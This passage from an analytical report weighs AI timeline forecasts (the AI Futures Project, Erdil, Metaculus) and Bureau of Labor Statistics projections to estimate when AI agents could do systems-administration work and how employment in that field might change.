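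This record is a reason to expect capable operations agents somewhat earlier than a cautious forecaster would guess. Many of the surprises came on tests that a program can grade, and much of operations work can be graded the same way. But the adjustment should be small, because Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and has forecast more accurately since. Anyone who already extrapolates the faster trend would count the same evidence twice by moving the date earlier again.

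The adjustment also applies only to forecasts of ability. None of these forecasts was about 99% reliability or permission to change a production system. Manifold's traders were too optimistic about whether there would be entry-level AI coders by 2026, a question closer to a whole job. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people with good records on AI earned them mostly on technical questions. In Kokotajlo's older scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, the technical predictions held up, but most of the political and cultural ones did not. How much authority companies give agents is probably more like the political and cultural questions, because it depends on managers, insurers and customers as well as on the models.

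### General AI by 2028 or by 2040

Forecasters disagree widely about when AI will be able to do nearly all work. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, now has one of the earliest forecasts. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately and substantially slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, enough to automate all white-collar work.

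Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI has sped up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

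They then extrapolated the recent improvement in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing what to try), which gives a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027. Extrapolating from what staff report about their own productivity gives mid-2028. Among the runs of their full model that match the 1.7 figure, the median is February 2027.

These methods are less independent than they look, because several use the same recent acceleration at one company. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn of possible modelling errors, but doubt that any would change the main conclusion. Their dates have moved a lot before. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that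 its developer would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Four months later, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported little further change, and the sharp revision followed in November.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects full automation much later, with a median date of 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He and Kokotajlo differ mainly over whether AI can keep speeding up AI research with a fixed supply of computers and real-world data. Kokotajlo gives more than a 50% chance that this process will produce vastly superhuman AI within about three years, while Erdil thinks the evidence supports only 10–20%.

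Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later, so past accuracy can't be used to choose between their forecasts. Someone can predict rapid progress on benchmarks and still expect general AI to arrive late if they think benchmarks leave out much of what jobs require. Epoch AI gives Erdil as an example.

If Lifland and colleagues are right, agents will be able to set up the clinic-booking company's account and diagnose its outages well before 2030. Cost and permission would then remain uncertain. Lifland and colleagues think AI companies are not on track to make such systems safe, which is a reason to withhold permission.

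Erdil's date implies much less about operations than it may seem to. Full automation arrives only when AI can do the last remaining job. If $T_i$ is the date when AI can do job $i$, then

$$T_{\text{full}}=\max(T_1,\dots,T_n)\ \ge\ T_{\text{operations}}.$$

A forecaster can therefore consistently expect capable operations agents in 2028 and full automation in 2040. Patel's summary doesn't define full automation, but if the term includes physical work such as plumbing or nursing, full automation could come long after capable operations agents. If general AI arrives early, it will almost certainly bring capable operations agents with it, but if it arrives late, those agents could still appear at almost any date.

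Suppose a forecaster is sure that agents will be able to do entry-level cloud work by 2030 if AI research speeds up as Kokotajlo expects, and thinks there is a 70% chance otherwise. With Erdil's upper figure of 20% for the speed-up, the overall probability is

$$0.20+0.80\times0.70=0.76.$$

Using 50% gives 0.85. A 30-point disagreement about general AI becomes a nine-point disagreement about cloud work. The assumed 70% matters more, and only operations tests can provide evidence about it.

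Some people who expect very capable AI soon don't expect it to replace workers immediately. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, predicts superintelligence by 2030 but rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could already automate white-collar work, because current models lack basic learning abilities. A new administrator gradually learns which of a company's alerts are harmless, while an agent has to rely on whatever notes its harness keeps. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that jobs will change radically but that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

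### Official projections for systems administrators

Employment forecasts instead predict how many people will hold a job. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that the number of network and computer systems administrators will fall 4% between 2024 and 2034. O*NET OnLine's *California Employment Trends 15-1244.00* gives the national totals as 331,500 in 2024 and 317,700 in 2034. The bureau still expects about 14,300 openings a year because many administrators will retire or change occupation.

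Earlier projections were higher. Meritize's *Network and Computer Systems Administrator* cites the bureau's projection of 5% growth for 2020–30. The bureau then projected 2% growth for 2022–32 and, as The Stack reported, a 3% decline for 2023–33. Although the periods differ, the projection has fallen nine points over a few editions, more than twice the size of the decline now projected.

AI was only part of the reason for the change. According to the government's explanation, quoted by Vault, software developers who specialise in devops are taking over some of the administrators' tasks. Employers are outsourcing others to companies that sell network management as a service, and administrators are automating routine work themselves. The Stack reports that the bureau also noted the impact of AI.

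In August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics replaced its 2024–34 projections with a set for 2025–35. The new *Employment Projections* (2026) forecasts 7.3% growth for computer and mathematical occupations as a whole but does not single out systems administrators. It also forecasts 25.1% growth, or 120,400 more jobs, in the industry that includes web hosting and computing infrastructure, partly because of demand for AI.

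Growth in that industry doesn't guarantee jobs for administrators. As the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) explains, its projections for industries feed into its projections for occupations. In simplified form, the number of people in an occupation is

$$E=\sum_i N_i\,a_i,$$

where $N_i$ is total employment in industry $i$ and $a_i$ is the share of its staff in that occupation. If hosting companies grow by 25.1% but administrators' share of their staff falls by more than a fifth, those companies will employ fewer administrators than before.

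These projections are weak evidence about AI agents because the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. The bureau considered adjusting for faster productivity growth in particular industries but had no data to base the adjustments on. It warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than in the past, and it describes the projections as a scenario rather than a forecast. It does adjust for AI's effects where it sees convincing evidence of them. *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* gives examples that include procurement clerks, legal secretaries and customer service representatives.

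### A crowd forecast that includes AI

Metaculus is a forecasting site where people compete for accuracy rankings and prizes without staking money. Its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* collects predictions of US employment that include AI's effects. Anyone can take part. Five professional forecasters with strong records also take part, and they must explain their predictions. Each published figure is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Metaculus resolves the questions on occupations using the Bureau of Labor Statistics' annual employment data.

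Metaculus has no question about systems administrators. Its closest question is about software developers, an imperfect substitute because some administrators' work is moving to developers. The table shows Metaculus's figures on 5 December 2026, with changes measured from 2025. Forecasters put a 25% chance on a result below the range in the last column and a 25% chance on one above it.

| Group | Year | Forecasters | Median change | Middle half of the forecast |
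|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 2027 | 42 | −1.4% | −6.5% to +2.5% |
| Software developers | 2030 | 45 | −6.7% | −21.9% to +5.3% |
| Software developers | 2035 | 61 | −10.4% | −31.8% to +4.9% |
| All US employment | 2030 | 42 | −0.9% | −6.2% to +3.2% |
| All US employment | 2035 | 61 | −2.2% | −11.3% to +4.5% |

The ranges of these forecasts matter more than the medians. Metaculus forecasters give at least a one-in-four chance that the US will have more software developers in 2030 than in 2025, and also at least a one-in-four chance that it will have lost more than a fifth of them. Metaculus's forecasts are well calibrated overall, but that record comes mostly from questions with shorter time horizons.

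In the first round, Metaculus reported that the most AI-exposed occupations would shrink by 17.2% by 2035, while the least exposed would grow by 4.6%. The label "most exposed" is misleading because the first figure is the average for the three occupations with the lowest forecasts, which were software developers, financial specialists and sales representatives for services. These are still the lowest three, but by December their average had risen to −9.6%. The Metaculus forecasts for these jobs thus became less pessimistic in a year when AI did better than most forecasters had expected. Metaculus gives no reason for the change, which could be partly due to a different mix of forecasters.

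Metaculus also asks what would happen to total employment if AI stopped improving on benchmarks. The median answers are a rise of 0.9% by 2030 and 0.7% by 2035. Comparing these with the ordinary forecasts suggests that further AI progress lowers expected employment by about two percentage points by 2030 and three by 2035. The comparison is rough because different groups answered the two questions.

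### How tasks become jobs, or don't

The number of people an employer needs depends on how much work there is as well as how much of it agents do. If the amount of work grows by a factor $w$ and agents save a share $s$ of the human time per unit of work, the demand for human labour changes by a factor of

$$w(1-s).$$

If agents save half of a team's time, the team needs twice as much work to keep everyone employed, and if they save two thirds, it needs three times as much. Google's engineers expect code changes to grow fourfold at most. If operations work grew that much, a team whose agents saved two thirds of its time would need a third more people. Operations work will probably grow more slowly than code changes, though, because many changes cause no trouble. Even without such growth, staff may move to other work, as Google's advertising database team did.

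One of Metaculus's forecasters also expects the "O-ring" effect, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, to protect jobs until about 2030. If a job fails whenever one of its parts fails, the employer still needs a person for any part that agents can't do. The university laboratory's only administrator may hand nine tasks out of ten to an agent, but the laboratory still has to employ that person to replace disks and approve risky changes. A company with 50 administrators can reduce its staff more easily, by giving the remaining tasks to fewer people.

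Employment can also fall for reasons other than agents. Suppose the booking company switches from a database maintained by an employee to one managed by its cloud provider. It no longer needs that employee's post, because the provider's staff and ordinary automation now do the work. Changes of job title can also lower the official count. If one administrator in 24 moved into a role that the government counts as software development, the statistics would show the whole projected loss of 13,800 jobs without anyone being out of work.

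A change in who gets hired may also not show up in total employment. An employer that gives its routine tickets to an agent may keep its senior engineers and stop recruiting juniors. Metaculus's forecasters expect unemployment among new graduates in all fields to reach 9.5% by 2030, up from about 6% when the hub began, even though they expect total employment to fall by only about 1%.

Job losses may also come years after the technology that causes them. Patrick Molgaard, one of the professional forecasters, points out that the number of photographic process workers took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015, although digital cameras had already made most of their work obsolete. At that rate, if agents became good enough in 2028 to replace most administrators, roughly three quarters of the jobs would still exist in 2030.
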